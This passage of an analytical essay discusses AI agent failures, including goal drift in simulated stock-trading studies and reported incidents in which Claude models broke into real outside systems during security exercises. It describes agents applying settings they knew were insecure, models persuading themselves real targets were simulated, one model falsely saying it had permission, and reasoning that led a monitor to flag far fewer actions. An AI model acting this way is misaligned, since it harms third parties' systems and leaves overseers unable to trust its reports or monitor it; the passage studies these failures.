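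The agents' written reasoning contains several errors that people also make. Some agents considered only how to carry out the next step, such as where to click to copy a threat, and never whether to copy it. Simmel describes a similar attention to the next step. Other agents noticed a problem but went ahead anyway. One wrote that the file permissions the user had asked for were insecure, named a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. Another noted that a 54-gigabyte disk could not hold a 20,000-gigabyte partition, then tried to create the partition because the user had asked for it.

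The agent that named the safer setting may only look weak-willed, because it may have judged that it ought to obey the user. Obeying her served its primary goal if that goal is to carry out instructions, but defeated it if the goal is to help her protect her files. In the second case, her instruction stated both the end and the means that defeats it.

We can use a reminder to test for inattention in an agent, as we can with the runner. When the researchers told agents to pause before each step and reflect on the context, the rate of setting out fell from 84 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 63 to 21 percent for Claude Opus 4. Most other models improved less. So inattention probably explains a good part of the problem in these two models, but some agents reflected as instructed and still did the wrong thing.

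*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a larger benchmark of 300 tasks for newer agents. It also covers systems in which one program divides a task into subtasks and another carries them out. Goals could easily be displaced in such a system, because the second program may be given only a subtask and not the reason for it.

### Keeping a temporary goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, came close to producing goal displacement on purpose. They had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of keeping carbon emissions low, but told them to pursue profit first as a step towards that goal. Once the fund reached a certain size, each model was supposed to detect this, buy only low-emission stocks and sell the others.

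The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each agent with one that had pursued low emissions from the start. If the comparison agent put 80 percent of its available money into low-emission stocks and the tested agent put in 60 percent, the tested agent scored 0.2. A separate score measured its failure to sell the stocks it had bought for profit.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 steps. The agents generally drifted more after longer profit phases and were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. In a harder version, simulated emails and news also urged them to keep pursuing profit. When the researchers asked afterwards what its goal was, GPT-4o mini gave one close to profit in a large majority of these runs. It seems to have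 replaced its primary goal rather than neglected a goal it still had. An agent that buys the right stocks but keeps the old ones is a better candidate for displacement.

Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, so the main cause was probably not that the agents lost track of instructions far back in a long text. When the researchers instead replaced the agents' past replies with the same kind of gibberish over and over, agents that had seen more of it drifted more. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

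Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' goal was profit throughout, and they kept to it almost without error for 30 steps despite messages urging them to cut emissions. The researchers then had each model take over from a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the stock-trading test.

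In one version, most models correctly identified their new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the stocks left over from the old goal. This may partly have been a misunderstanding, since in a related test GPT-5-mini recovered fully once it was told explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held.

This persistence resembles habit, but it does not require a stored value strengthened by practice. The models did not learn from rewards during these tasks, and some continued a pattern that another model had started. The persistence should be easier to stop than a rat's habit, because one can edit the record or start a new one.

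### Signs that the surroundings were real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In July, Anthropic had described the models as honestly mistaking real systems for part of a simulation. After more tests, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did.

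The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said it was dealing with real systems in only 1 percent of its steps.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The original model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, while the copies saw each item without those instructions. Someone who has been told that she is in an exercise should need more evidence than someone who hasn't, but not unlimited evidence. Suppose a model starts out 90 percent sure that it is in an ordinary simulation, with a 9 percent chance that it has been connected to the real internet by mistake and a 1 percent chance that it is in a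 perfect replica of the internet. It then sees details that would certainly appear on the real internet or in a perfect replica, but in only one ordinary simulation in a thousand.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Real internet | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Perfect replica | 0.01 | 0.10 |

On these invented numbers, the model should now be fairly sure that it is on the real internet. It can avoid this conclusion by moving its confidence from the ordinary simulation to the perfect replica. No detail could then be evidence against its belief that it is in a simulation, because a perfect replica would look exactly like the real internet. Mythos 5 did something similar when it mistook real organizations' reactions to its actions for scripted parts of the exercise.

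In another of the incidents, an internal research model did investigate. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly decided that it was a sealed replica. It read 31 percent of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model read 66 percent of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion three times out of four. In the original run, the model eventually recognized the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, it stopped only 5.5 percent of the time.

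Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that its target was a real company's system, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none. This looks like plain negligence, since the second question was enough to expose the error and the model almost never asked it.

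A model's excuses can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could, because the reasoning led the system to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### Bad reasoning or a trained goal

We can read these incidents in two ways. The models may have been unwilling to harm anyone but reasoned badly about where they were. Or training may have given them such a strong drive to complete tasks that they continued regardless and then found beliefs to justify it, as Korsgaard suspects the addict does. If bad reasoning was the problem, a model that changes its belief should act differently, whereas a model with too strong a drive should find another justification and continue.

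Anthropic edited the records and ran the models again from the edited points:

| Model | Change to the record | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the target was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | Always gave up its planned route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | Stronger signs that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
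| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that forbade access | Acted against it in 23% of runs, mostly by only reading |
| Internal model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | Always stopped |
| Internal model | Permission to abandon a broken task without penalty | Gave up within four turns of losing its original target |

Opus 4.7 fits the first reading fairly well. It already believed the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but evidence about permission did. Mythos 5 fits it badly. At one point, the added signs raised the rate at which it said its target might be real from 11 to 88 percent, yet it went ahead about as often as before. However, a model that says its target might be real may still think this unlikely, and the plain statement did stop Mythos 5's planned attack. It may have cared about not harming real systems but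 required near certainty before it would stop, which would be reckless. If damaging a real system is 100 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good, it should stop whenever the chance that the system is real is above 1 percent.

When asked to justify its actions, Mythos 5 often became more certain that its target was simulated. In one exchange, it put the chance that the target was real at 5 percent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 percent when asked why it was going ahead, although it had learned nothing new about the target. In 56 percent of the cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, it responded to this question by insisting that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent. A reasoner who had only misread the evidence would have no reason to change her estimate when someone pointed out what followed from it.

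Some of the persistence may have come from the model copying its earlier actions rather than from a belief or a goal. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems the exercise covered. The model stopped at once 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since. This resembles the pattern-copying in the stock-trading experiments, and would explain why the model's recent actions could outweigh an instruction it had just obeyed.

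The two readings also overlap, because training can teach a model to reason badly. Much of Claude's training takes place in simulated environments, where it is correct to conclude "this is a simulation". A model that draws the same conclusion in the real world makes much the same error as the CoinRun agent that runs to the wall. Anthropic found no single cause in the training. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in a few percent of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common during training, so the training does not seem to have rewarded them consistently.

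But Anthropic reduced the problem by training another version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks in which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. This fits the idea that a drive to finish distorts the reasoning, though the extra training may also have improved the reasoning directly.

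Researchers could tell the readings apart by keeping the evidence the same and changing what the model gains by misreading it. They could give two copies the same record and the same signs of a real system. One copy could finish its task only by attacking that system, while the other would get full credit for stopping. If the model merely reasons badly, both copies should judge the system to be real equally often. If its drive to finish shapes its beliefs, the copy that needs the attack should judge the system to be simulated more often. The internal model's readiness to give up when it could do so without penalty suggests that the drive matters, but that test measured only what the model did, not whether its belief about where it was would also have changed.
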